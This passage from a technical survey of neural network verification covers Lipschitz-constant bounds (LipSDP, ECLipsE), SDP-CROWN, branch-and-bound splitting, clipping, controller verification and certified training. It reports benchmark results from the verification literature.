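The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and the solver has to work with all the rows together. On a nine-core processor in 2019, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. LipSDP-Layer has far fewer unknowns, but its matrix is just as large, and it still took 473 seconds for 3,000 neurons.

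For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the layers into groups, bound each group's Lipschitz constant and multiply the bounds. With this method, LipSDP-Neuron handled 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. However, multiplying the bounds reintroduces the error of the norm product wherever the network was split.

Later papers sometimes say that the computation LipSDP requires grows exponentially with network depth. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that LipSDP has polynomial-time guarantees, but that it and its faster variants generally scale much worse than the norm product.

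*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) exploits the zeros in the matrix to replace the large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This reduces computation without loosening the bound, and it helps most in deep networks.

### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

In LipSDP's matrix, only blocks for neighbouring layers interact. Xu and Sivaranjani use this to break the condition into a sequence of conditions on matrices the size of a single layer. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, the sequence starts with M₀ = I and continues with

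Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

Each Mᵢ has to be positive definite, meaning that vᵀMᵢv > 0 for every non-zero v. It then has a direct meaning: if the input changes by Δx, the outputs of layer i change by some Δr with

ΔrᵀMᵢΔr ≤ ‖Δx‖².

The possible changes at layer i therefore lie in an ellipsoid, and the next step uses only this ellipsoid and the next weight matrix. The Lipschitz bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W M⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the last weight matrix and M is the last matrix in the sequence.

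The small conditions together are equivalent to the large one, so replacing it with them loses no tightness. The loss comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time, as ECLipsE does, rather than all at once for the final bound, as LipSDP does. ECLipsE chooses the multipliers of layer i to make the next layer's pre-activations change as little as possible and then fixes them, but they may be a poor choice for later layers. This takes one small semidefinite program per layer, so the total work grows in proportion to depth.

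ECLipsE-Fast doesn't solve any semidefinite programs. It uses a single multiplier per layer, given by the formula

λᵢ = 2/σᵢ,

where σᵢ is the largest eigenvalue of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. This gives up the separate weighting of neurons, and it also ignores the next layer's weights. For the function ReLU(10x₁) + 10 ReLU(x₂), ECLipsE gives the exact 14.1, since there is no later layer to overlook. ECLipsE-Fast gives 71.6, which is better than the norm product but looser than the 55.5 from the best single multiplier.

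Xu and Sivaranjani report that their algorithms were up to several thousand times faster than earlier methods on deep networks, with bounds that were very close or better. A greedy method can give a better bound than LipSDP in such a test if LipSDP has to split the network to finish.

### Using the input region

To bound the local constant instead, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, restrict the input to an l2 ball and give every neuron its own slope limits. The algorithm works forward through the network:

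1. From the current ellipsoid, compute a Lipschitz bound for each pre-activation in the next layer. These are the square roots of the diagonal entries of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ.
2. Multiply each bound by the ball's radius. The pre-activation can't move further than this from its value at the centre, which gives an interval.
3. Find the smallest and largest slopes of the activation on that interval.
4. Use these limits to choose the multipliers, compute the next ellipsoid and move on.

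If a tanh unit's input lies between 1 and 2, its slope limits narrow from [0, 1] to about [0.07, 0.42]. (The paper's printed formula for tanh gives too low an upper limit when the interval contains zero, where the slope reaches 1, but its general definition is correct.) A ReLU whose input interval excludes zero has a known slope of 0 or 1 and adds no error. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower limits never loosen the best bound from the full matrix inequality.

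The algorithm has three versions. "Acc" uses a multiplier for each neuron. "Fast" uses one per layer but still solves a small semidefinite program, which "CF" replaces with a formula. CF takes almost no time, but it has to widen the slope limits again so that one of them is zero.

The speed tests used randomly generated networks with five inputs, two outputs and an input ball of radius 1. On networks of up to 25 layers, Acc's bounds were about as tight as LipSDP-Neuron's or tighter, and its running time grew roughly linearly with depth. On networks of 30 to 70 layers, LipSDP exceeded the one-hour limit when run on the whole network, so the comparison ran it on groups of ten layers, with three processes in parallel. Acc ran without parallel processing and was slightly slower in the tests that varied depth, but generally faster in those that varied width.

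Split LipSDP-Neuron's bound was more than 10⁷ times Acc's in one of these tests and more than 10⁹ times Acc's in another. These ratios reflect more than the quality of the relaxation, because Acc bounded a local constant and LipSDP a global one, which can be far larger, and LipSDP also lost accuracy at every cut. Xu and Sivaranjani attribute the largest ratios to networks that were nearly flat over the chosen ball.

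A more informative test is to shrink the ball. Automatic differentiation gives the Jacobian at the centre, and its norm is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, so a certified upper bound close to that norm must be nearly exact. Xu and Sivaranjani reduced the radius from 5 to 1/3,125 for a 30-layer network with leaky ReLUs. The Jacobian's norm at the centre was 0.0015, and the product of the layers' norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. Acc's bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and Fast's at 1/125, and both approached the Jacobian's norm for the smallest balls.

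The method should behave this way, because once every interval excludes zero, the network is linear on the ball and only one Jacobian is possible. At larger radii, the Jacobian may be larger elsewhere in the ball, so the test can't distinguish a loose bound from a real increase in the constant.

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to have small derivatives. For each of 20 inputs, they computed a certified radius, the l2 distance within which no perturbation can change the label. The average radius from Fast's local bounds was 6.14 times the average from the norm product of 236. For large input regions they recommend the global algorithms, because the local constant is then close to the global one and takes more computation to bound.

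### Why separate intervals suit l2 balls poorly

Lipschitz bounds don't account for the direction in which an output moves. Linear bound propagation does, but it constructs its bounding lines over a box around the ball, which causes the geometric loss described earlier.

The sum of −ReLU(zᵢ) over 100 neurons, with z in a ball of radius 1 around zero, has a true minimum of −10. The chords give the lower bound −½ Σ zᵢ − 50. On the ball, the first term is at least −5, so the bound is −55. Almost all of the error comes from the constant −50 rather than the slopes. The constant is that low only because the bound must also hold at the corners of the box enclosing the ball.

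### SDP-CROWN: one more parameter per layer

*SDP-CROWN* keeps the slopes from bound propagation and recomputes the constant for the ball. Suppose the backward pass has reached the expression c·ReLU(z), and ordinary propagation has proposed the slopes g for a lower bound g·z + h. The best constant h is the minimum of

c·ReLU(z) − g·z

over the ball of radius R around z₀. The limit on ‖z − z₀‖ links all the neurons, which makes this minimum hard to compute directly.

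A multiplier λ > 0 removes the link. Inside the ball, R² − ‖z − z₀‖² is never negative, so subtracting λ/2 times this quantity can only lower the expression. What remains is a separate quadratic problem for each neuron, with the solution

h = −½ [λ(R² − ‖z₀‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λz₀ᵢ, gᵢ + λz₀ᵢ, 0). *SDP-CROWN* derives the same formula from a semidefinite relaxation. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so gradient steps can tune it together with the lower slopes of α-CROWN. Traditional semidefinite methods need about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons, while this one adds a single number.

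For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives the exact minimum,

h = −R‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂.

Ordinary propagation gives the same expression with the l1 norm, which explains the factor of up to √n mentioned earlier. In the example with 100 neurons, the constant rises from −50 to −5. The slopes contribute −5 either way, so the final bound improves by a factor of 5.5, from −55 to the true value of −10.

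In deeper layers the method also needs a ball that contains the pre-activations. The simplest way to find its radius is to multiply the input radius by the norms of all the layers so far, so the norm product returns. If those norms are large, the ball may be much too big to help. A ball also fits badly when a layer stretches some directions much more than others, and the paper gives versions of the formula for ellipsoids and for the intersection of an ellipsoid with the usual box.

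### Certified accuracy and time

The experiments used networks retrained to have a Lipschitz constant of at most about 1, which keeps these balls small. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images that each method certified under l2 perturbations, with the average seconds per image in brackets. For the norm product, the time is the total needed to compute the constant. The PGD column gives an upper limit on the percentage that any method could certify.

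| Network | l2 radius | PGD limit | Norm product | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.0 | 54 | 29 (0.02) | 1.5 (1.2) | 41 (173) | 32.5 (2.5) |
| Large convolutional, MNIST | 0.3 | 84 | 77 (1) | 0 (66) | 0 (309) | 79.5 (88) |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 24/255 | 59.5 | 33 (0.3) | 0 (8.7) | 3 (290) | 49.5 (16) |
| CNN-C, CIFAR-10 | 24/255 | 47 | 36.5 (0.2) | 24.5 (5.8) | 35.5 (96) | 42.5 (10) |
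| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.5 | 47.5 (1.2) | 2.5 (47) | 6 (286) | 63.5 (73) |

The last network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. α-CROWN certified almost nothing on it, and the cuts and splitting in GCP-CROWN added only a few percentage points within the 300-second limit, even though the solver that generated the cuts took the l2 constraint into account. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% and took about 1.5 times as long as α-CROWN.

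The norm product is the harder baseline to beat, because training had kept it small. On the large MNIST network, it certified 77% in one second, and SDP-CROWN added 2.5 points but took 88 seconds per image. On the large CIFAR-10 network, SDP-CROWN added 16 points. LipSDP finished on only some of the networks and was at most two points better than the norm product. Its unsplit version took an hour to reach 38.5% on CNN-C.

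On the small fully connected network, a full semidefinite relaxation, which models the interactions between neurons directly, was tighter than SDP-CROWN. It certified 53% of the images, one percentage point below the PGD limit, while GCP-CROWN certified 41%. It took about 18 minutes per image, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so it was impractical on all the other networks.

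These results come from networks trained in a way that limited their l2 sensitivity but reduced their accuracy somewhat. The large CIFAR-10 network classified 74% of unperturbed images correctly, and the fully connected MNIST network only 79%. Ordinary training usually produces layers with much larger norms, which would also enlarge the balls that SDP-CROWN relies on.

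## Splitting the problem into smaller regions

Linear bounds generally become tighter on a smaller region, because each neuron has a narrower range and therefore a smaller triangle. A verifier can divide a problem into parts, bound each part with the same fast method and keep the worst result.

For example, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) has a maximum of 1 on the unit square, but the chord gives an upper bound of 3/2, and no choice of lower slope improves it. If the square is split into quarters, x − y never changes sign on two of them, so the neuron is stable there and the bound is exact. On the upper right quarter, x − y ranges only from −1/2 to 1/2, and the bound is 5/4. The lower left quarter gives 3/4. The overall bound is therefore 5/4, which reduces the excess from 1/2 to 1/4. In general, a square of side s in the upper right corner gives a bound of 1 + s/2.

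### Branch and bound

Suppose a verifier has to prove that this maximum is at most 1.1. If it halved every square each time, it would need squares of side 1/8, or 64 in total. Branch and bound takes fewer because it splits only the parts that need it:

1. Bound the output on the whole region. Stop if the bound proves the property.
2. Choose a split, and bound the output on each part.
3. Discard every part whose bound proves the property. If a search finds a counterexample in any part, report it and stop.
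4. Choose one of the remaining parts and return to step 2. The property holds once no parts remain.

In the example, only the upper right quarter has a bound above 1.1. Splitting it into four leaves one square above 1.1, with a bound of 9/8. Splitting that square into four lowers the worst bound to 17/16, which completes the proof with ten parts instead of 64.

The search can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, prove that the worst bound over any partition is valid for the whole region, because the worst input must lie in some part and that part's bound covers it. Stopping after the first round above would give 5/4, which is better than 3/2. To get a numerical bound for the whole region, a user must also include the discarded parts, using either their own bounds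 or the limit of 1.1 that they satisfied.

### How fast the gap closes

Anderson and colleagues also show that the gap vanishes as the parts shrink. Their result covers the triangle relaxation, solved as a linear program, for a network with one layer of ReLUs and output c·ReLU(Wx). The gap is at most LD, where L is a finite constant and D is the largest diameter of any part, meaning the Euclidean distance between its two furthest points.

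For a single partition this says little, because a large enough L always exists. The gap is sure to vanish only if one L works for every partition, which the paper states as a condition. For one layer, the triangle's height provides such a constant. The height is at most a quarter of the width of the neuron's interval, and that width is at most ‖wᵢ‖D, where wᵢ is the neuron's row of weights. Hence

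gap ≤ (D/4) Σ max(cᵢ, 0)‖wᵢ‖.

The upper bound uses the chord only for positive coefficients, so only those count. This argument also avoids a weak step in the published proof, the assumption that a single input puts every neuron at its lower limit. The gap also vanishes in deeper networks if the pre-activation bounds are at least as tight as interval bounds, which narrow in proportion to the input box. However, the constant of proportionality can be very large.

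Halving D halves the guaranteed gap, but for a box with equal sides it requires halving each of the d dimensions, which makes 2ᵈ parts. That is 32 parts for five inputs, about a billion for 30, and about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. Branch and bound can avoid most of these parts when the difficult inputs lie close together, but those inputs may be spread out.

Anderson and colleagues give a second partition that makes the relaxation exact without shrinking the parts towards zero size. It groups inputs by which neurons they turn on. For one layer of n neurons, it needs at most 2ⁿ linear programs, however many inputs there are.

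The same analysis bounds the relaxation's error by Σ max(cᵢ, 0)hᵢ, where hᵢ is the height of neuron i's triangle. Splitting on a neuron removes its term, so when there is time for only one split, the best choice by this measure is the neuron with the largest term. Anderson and colleagues tested this rule on a flower classifier with four input features and three ReLU outputs. The unsplit linear program certified none of ten inputs. Splitting on the neuron chosen by the rule certified all ten and raised the average time from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds, while splitting on either of the other two certified none. The test supports the rule, but the network is too small to show how splitting scales.

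### Inputs or neurons

An input split cuts the box along one coordinate. It can narrow every neuron's range at once, and it works for any activation function. A neuron split considers separately the cases where one ReLU is on and off, which makes that ReLU exact in each case. For max(x, y), a single neuron split gives the exact bound of 1, because the output is x in one case and y in the other, and both are at most 1. Repeatedly halving the square with input splits never gives exactly 1, because the bound on the smaller square in the top corner always exceeds 1 by s/2, where s is that square's side length.

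Input splitting usually takes less computation when a network has few inputs, and neuron splitting when it has many inputs but not too many unstable neurons. The tools in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, follow this pattern. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both. Input splitting suits ACAS Xu, a standard test set for aircraft collision avoidance, because it has only five inputs, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR image.

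Which input or neuron to split matters as much as whether to split inputs or neurons. Akinwande and colleagues describe the usual rules for choosing. The simplest input rule cuts the longest side of the box, even if the output hardly depends on that input. A better rule weights each side's length by the input's coefficient in the current linear bound. For neurons, the BaBSR rule uses existing bounds to estimate how much each split would help. Filtered smart branching takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes actual bounds for each, and picks the candidate with the best result. It takes longer per split than BaBSR but usually makes a better choice, and α,β-CROWN uses a version with a short candidate list by default.

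### Putting a neuron split into the bound

A verifier that splits on a neuron but only fixes its state loses some of the information in the split. In the tent network y = x + 1 − 2 ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the "on" case gives y = 1 − x and the "off" case gives y = 1 + x. If the verifier still allows every x from −1 to 1 in both cases, both upper bounds are 2, the same as the bound from the unsplit relaxation with a lower slope of 0 or 1. The verifier has left out the constraints x ≥ 0 in the first case and x ≤ 0 in the second.

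Beta-CROWN, published in 2021, adds this fact through a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the "on" case βx is never negative, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid:

y ≤ 1 − x + βx.

The largest value of the right-hand side over the box is 1 + |β − 1|, which is 1 when β = 1. The "off" case works the same way with −βx, and the two cases together give the true maximum.

In a deeper network, the constraint applies to a neuron's pre-activation z rather than to an input. When the backward pass reaches that neuron, it adds βz to its expression and continues towards the input. Gradient steps tune β together with the lower slopes, as with the multipliers for cuts in GCP-CROWN. A graphics processor can do this for many parts at once.

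The multipliers also help to rule out impossible activation patterns. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x − 0.1) and another computes ReLU(−x − 0.1). They are never on together, but splitting on both still creates a case where they are. The constraints for that case are x − 0.1 ≥ 0 and −x − 0.1 ≥ 0. Adding β times each of them to an upper bound changes it by

β(x − 0.1) + β(−x − 0.1) = −0.2β.

The bound falls without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the case. Without the multipliers, it would have to bound a part that contains no inputs, as the splitting method for Lipschitz constants did. Constraints on neurons in deeper layers reach the input only through relaxations, so the verifier may have to fix more neurons before it detects a contradiction.

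### Splitting other activations

A split at zero makes ReLU linear on both sides, but no single split does this for sigmoid, tanh or multiplication. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues published in 2025, splits a pre-activation at a chosen point s into the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s, and computes new linear bounds for each. For z² on [−1, 1], the chord that serves as the upper bound is the constant 1, which is too high by 1 at z = 0. After a split at 0, the chords are −z and z, and the largest error is 1/4. Each halving of the intervals divides the largest error by four, but the error never reaches zero.

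To choose a split, GenBaB estimates how much each candidate would tighten the output bound. Akinwande and colleagues explain that a full backward pass for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB uses linear bounds that relate each candidate directly to the input.

Vision transformers, image classifiers that combine many kinds of nonlinear operation, are a demanding test. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that uses two small vision transformers, with roughly 70,000 parameters each, and sets ε = 1/255. The benchmark's designers removed problems that basic linear bounds could easily prove and problems with known counterexamples. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on the remaining problems with a limit of 100 seconds each, and it proved 59% of them. Their addition to the tool raised this to 61% and cut the average time per proof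 from 22 to 11 seconds.

### Clipping away settled inputs

A bound that is too loose to prove a limit over a whole region often still proves it for part of the region. Suppose the goal is to prove that max(x, y) is at most 1.1 on the unit square. The linear upper bound is (x + y + 1)/2, which is at most 1.1 wherever x + y ≤ 1.2, so only inputs with x + y > 1.2 remain to be checked. Clip-and-Verify uses this inequality, which bound propagation has already produced, to remove the proven inputs before the next round.

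The faster version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the region to the smallest box that contains the open inputs. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.2. The bound on the new box is 1.4, which settles more inputs and raises both lower limits to 0.4. Two more clips leave the box from 0.8 to 1 in each direction, where the bound is 1.1. Repeated clipping proves the property without splitting the region. A formula gives the new limits for each inequality, and the computation grows linearly with the number of inputs. With several inequalities, the method applies each one separately and keeps the tightest limits.

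Complete clipping doesn't replace the open inputs with a box. Instead, it bounds selected pre-activations directly under the inequality. For a neuron that computes x + y, the first clipped box gives a lower limit of 0.4, while the inequality itself gives 1.2. In general the task is to minimise a·x + c over a box with centre x₀ and radii εⱼ, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0. With a multiplier β ≥ 0, the best lower bound is the largest value of

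(a + βg)·x₀ + c + βh − Σ |aⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ.

As β increases, this expression changes slope only where some aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. Sorting those points finds the exact maximum in time proportional to n log n for n inputs. When there are several inequalities, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time and may stop short of the best bound, but any value it reaches is valid. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the Gurobi solver, limited to ten iterations. The new algorithm took 0.0028 seconds per round and Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, with similar average errors.

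Splitting on a neuron also gives inequalities on the input. In the "on" case, z ≥ 0. This condition isn't linear in the input x, but linear propagation has already found an upper bound z ≤ A·x + c, so every input in this case must satisfy A·x + c ≥ 0. These inequalities accumulate as the verifier fixes more neurons, and if they leave the input box empty, the case is impossible.

Clipping addresses a practical weakness of neuron splitting. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing verifiers usually keep the pre-activation bounds they computed at the start and tighten only the output bound after each split, because recomputing all the bounds takes too long. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recomputation could take 10 seconds for each part, while evaluating the existing linear bounds on a clipped box took 0.3 seconds.

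The next table compares the versions on three sets of problems where the verifier splits inputs. The lsnc problems concern the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys covers networks used in databases and video streaming. Parts are in millions, and times are totals in seconds for the problems proved.

| Method | lsnc: parts | Time | ACAS Xu: parts | Time | nn4sys: parts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
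| No clipping | 142.3 | 115 | 7.15 | 281 | 4.44 | 1,581 |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 | 99 | 3.12 | 151 | 2.69 | 1,194 |
| Relaxed clipping, after each split | 66.4 | 98 | 2.56 | 150 | 2.30 | 1,166 |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 | 84 | 1.53 | 169 | 2.14 | 2,846 |

Clipping works better after a split than before it because each half can use the inequality to shrink its own box. Complete clipping reduced the number of lsnc parts by 96% compared with no clipping, but each part took about eleven times as long as with the best relaxed version, so the total time fell by only 14%. On nn4sys, complete clipping removed few additional parts and more than doubled the time. The times without clipping may come from competition hardware, so comparisons among the other rows are more reliable. Clipping hardly changed the number of problems proved. Every version proved 40 on lsnc and 194 on nn4sys, and clipping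 raised the ACAS Xu total from 138 to 139.

The extra work saves time overall on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues verified the stability of a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor over a large set of states, with a three-day limit. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish in time. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. For a larger set of states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

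### Controllers in a feedback loop

When a network controls a physical system, its output changes the state it receives as input at the next step, so errors in the bounds can build up over time as well as through the layers. CLIPPER, the 2026 verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, applies branch and bound to the whole sequence of steps. It can split the initial state, a later state, or a neuron in the controller. It estimates the benefit of each possible split from the gradient of the output bound.

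In tests on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for such systems, CLIPPER solved ten and the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. The systems had 2 to 12 state variables and ran for 10 to 50 steps, and their controllers had 50 to 512 hidden neurons. CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold, and for the four that don't, it computed bounds on the states the system can reach. CORA's bounds on the reachable states were the tightest of any tool on six problems, and CLIPPER's were the tightest on two. CORA was also faster on some problems, including a simulated car, which took CORA 13 seconds and CLIPPER 79.

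With 96 parts in both cases, splitting later states gave a final set of states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller by volume than splitting only the initial state, but took 15% to 25% longer. CLIPPER never split a neuron in these tests, because most of the error came from relaxing the equations of motion. In the car's controller, only 7 of 500 neurons were unstable during the first pass.

A controller that uses camera images proved much harder. For an emergency braking system, earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, leaving 2,752, in experiments that took 120 hours on a graphics processor. The 1,116 figure may overstate how much the network bounds contributed, since one of the three methods for settling a cell used only a braking-distance argument.

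### Results from the verification competitions

In 2025, the main competition for neural network verifiers ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Each problem had its own time limit, and the limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. α,β-CROWN, which now included clipping, came first, followed by NeuralSAT, which combines case splitting with learning from contradictions, and then PyRAT. The organisers planned to present the next results in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

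Zhou and colleagues' runs on problems from earlier competitions give some idea of how many problems remain unsolved, which placings don't show. The table shows the number of properties proved with neuron splits, with and without clipping and cuts. The cuts come from BICCOS, which infers them from earlier splits. The upper limit is the most properties that any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | Upper limit | Splitting only | With cuts | With clipping | With both | Share proved with both |
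|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 29 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 72 | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 168 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 78% |
| TinyImageNet | 157 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 92% |

The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the TinyImageNet network has 3.6 million. The time limit for both was 100 seconds per problem. These shares are high for networks of this size, but they come from selected benchmark problems and may not hold for other networks with the same number of parameters.

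### Where splitting stops paying

Each neuron split can double the number of parts, while the error usually falls much more slowly. Suppose 40 neurons contribute equally to the error limit of Anderson and colleagues. Halving the limit in every part requires splitting 20 neurons, which can create about a million parts. If a few neurons cause most of the error, a good branching rule finds them early, so the first splits help much more and later splits remove less and less.

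On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks, splitting came much closer to the upper limit on certified images for the smaller network than for the larger one. For the smaller network, splitting alone certified 45.5% of images, and adding cuts raised this to 48.5%, close to the limit of 50%. Adding only clipping certified no more images but reduced the average time from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds. For the larger network, splitting alone certified 47%, and adding both cuts and clipping raised this to 51.5%. The limit was 65%, which leaves 13.5% of the images undecided.

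## Training networks whose bounds are tight

The gap between a bound and the true sensitivity depends on the network as well as the method, even when the networks compute the same function. On the interval [−1, 1], both ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 1) − 1 equal x. As shown earlier, treating the derivative factors as independent gives the two-neuron version a Lipschitz bound of 2. In the one-neuron version, x + 1 is never negative, so the neuron is always on and the bound is exactly 1.

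Halving the output weights of the two-neuron version also lowers its bound to 1. But the network then computes x/2, whose true constant is 1/2, so the bound is still twice the true value. A smaller bound after training can therefore reflect lower true sensitivity, a smaller gap, or both.

### Penalties and losses

Since only unstable neurons add error to linear bounds and later weights magnify it, training can tighten the bounds by moving pre-activation intervals away from zero or by keeping the weights small. A more direct approach, certified training, computes the loss from the bounds themselves. The usual classification loss for one example is

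log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)),

where mⱼ is the correct class's margin over class j. Certified training replaces each margin with its guaranteed lower bound. The result is at least as large as the worst loss any permitted input can cause, and training can reduce it by making the network more robust or by making the bounds tighter.

In 2018, Wang and colleagues added their sensitivity measure, the volume of the output box, to the ordinary loss with a weight of 10⁻⁶. They compared this with penalties on the layers' norms and on the Jacobian, using one training run per method on MNIST. "Not certified" is the share of test images for which Wong and Kolter's fast bound could not rule out an error.

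| Training | Test error (%) | Not certified (%) | Volume of output box | Size of Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 96.55 | 4.58 × 10¹² | 17.47 |
| Penalty on layer norms | 0.95 | 97.53 | 7.11 × 10¹³ | 12.49 |
| Penalty on Jacobian | 2.74 | 71.73 | 4.45 × 10⁷ | 2.75 |
| Penalty on volume | 2.26 | 12.62 | 5.53 × 10³ | 7.75 |

The volume penalty more than doubled the test error but left far fewer images uncertified. The drop in volume corresponds to a fall in the average side length across the ten outputs from about 18 to 2.4.

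The volume and the uncertified share both come from the same relaxation, so they can't distinguish lower sensitivity from a smaller gap. The Jacobian column measures actual derivatives at the data points. The volume penalty more than halved them, so sensitivity probably fell. The Jacobian penalty reduced them further but left an output box with 8,000 times the volume. This suggests that the volume penalty also narrowed the gap, although derivatives at the data points may differ from those nearby.

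In a second test on a smaller network, Wong and Kolter's certified training left 14.5% of test images uncertified, compared with 24.5% for the volume penalty. Its output boxes had about 25 times the volume, but the label depends on margins rather than box size. Its test error was also higher, at 7.3% compared with 3.25%.

### Training with local Lipschitz bounds

For l2 perturbations, the product of the layers' norms bounds the network's sensitivity and is fast to compute, but training a network to keep it small reduces accuracy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, use a local version of this bound. For each input, they use interval propagation to find the neurons whose outputs stay constant throughout the perturbation set. They then delete the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices and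 multiply the norms of the smaller matrices.

An ordinary ReLU is constant only when its input is below 0. Huang and colleagues therefore cap each ReLU at a learned limit θ, so that it is also constant when its input is above θ. An extra penalty encourages input intervals that lie entirely below 0 or above θ.

An example from the paper has two hidden layers, both with the weight matrix diag(3, 2, 1), and an output that sums the second layer's three neurons. The input is (1, −1, 0), and perturbations have length at most 0.1. The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6. With ordinary ReLUs, deleting the neurons that stay constant under these perturbations lowers the bound to 12.7, while the true local constant is about 9.1. If the ReLUs are capped at θ = 1, only the third neuron in each layer can vary, so the true constant falls to 1 and the bound equals it.

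On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length up to 36/255, an eight-layer network with ordinary training classified 87.5% of test images correctly, but the method certified none of them. A network trained with BCP, an earlier method that relies on the global constant, reached 65.7% accuracy, with 51.3% certified. Training with the local bound raised these figures to 70.7% and 54.3%. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of values, raised them to 77.4% and 60.7%.

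Most of the improvement required training with the local bound. When Huang and colleagues applied the local bound to the finished BCP network, the certified share rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. On the network trained with the local bound, the certified share was 54.3% using the local bound and 51.0% using the global bound.

However, the share of images that withstood the PGD attack but couldn't be certified didn't shrink. It was 9.5% for BCP and 10.5% for the new method, because the share that withstood PGD also rose, from 60.8% to 64.8%. The tighter bound seems to have allowed a more accurate network rather than one that was easier to verify.

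### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that interval propagation usually gave the best results in certified training, even though it was the loosest method they tested. The table shows certified shares for convolutional networks, each trained and certified with the same relaxation, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tightness is the area under the curve of certified share against radius, measured on an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way.

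| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Loss can jump | Strong reaction to weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 | No | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 | Yes | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 | No | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | Out of memory | Yes | Yes |

hBox treats linear layers and stable neurons exactly, but bounds each unstable neuron by two constants. A tighter relaxation beat intervals in only one of six combinations of dataset and network, by 0.7 percentage points.

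On a fully connected MNIST network, training with hBox certified 57.0% of images, while training with intervals certified 74.0%. hBox is never looser than intervals, so it can certify every image that intervals certify on the same network. If training always found the best weights for each relaxation, hBox would do at least as well, so the gap must come from the search for good weights.

Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is that the loss can jump. Take the network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a trainable parameter w. For every w from −1 to 1, the true minimum of y is 1. CROWN chooses the lower slope by area, so it uses slope 0 when w ≤ 0 and gets the exact lower bound, 1. When w becomes positive, it switches to slope 1 and the lower bound falls to w, close to 0. The gradient is zero just before the jump, so it gives no indication that a gradient step across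 this point will lower the bound.

The other cause is that the bounds can change sharply when the weights change slightly. Jovanović and colleagues call this the relaxation's "sensitivity", which is different from a network's sensitivity to changes in its input. To measure it, they shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient, write the output bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ, and take the highest degree that can occur. For intervals the degree is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear in δ. For CROWN or DeepZ on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the upper limit on the degree is 60,000. A loss built on such a complicated bound can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

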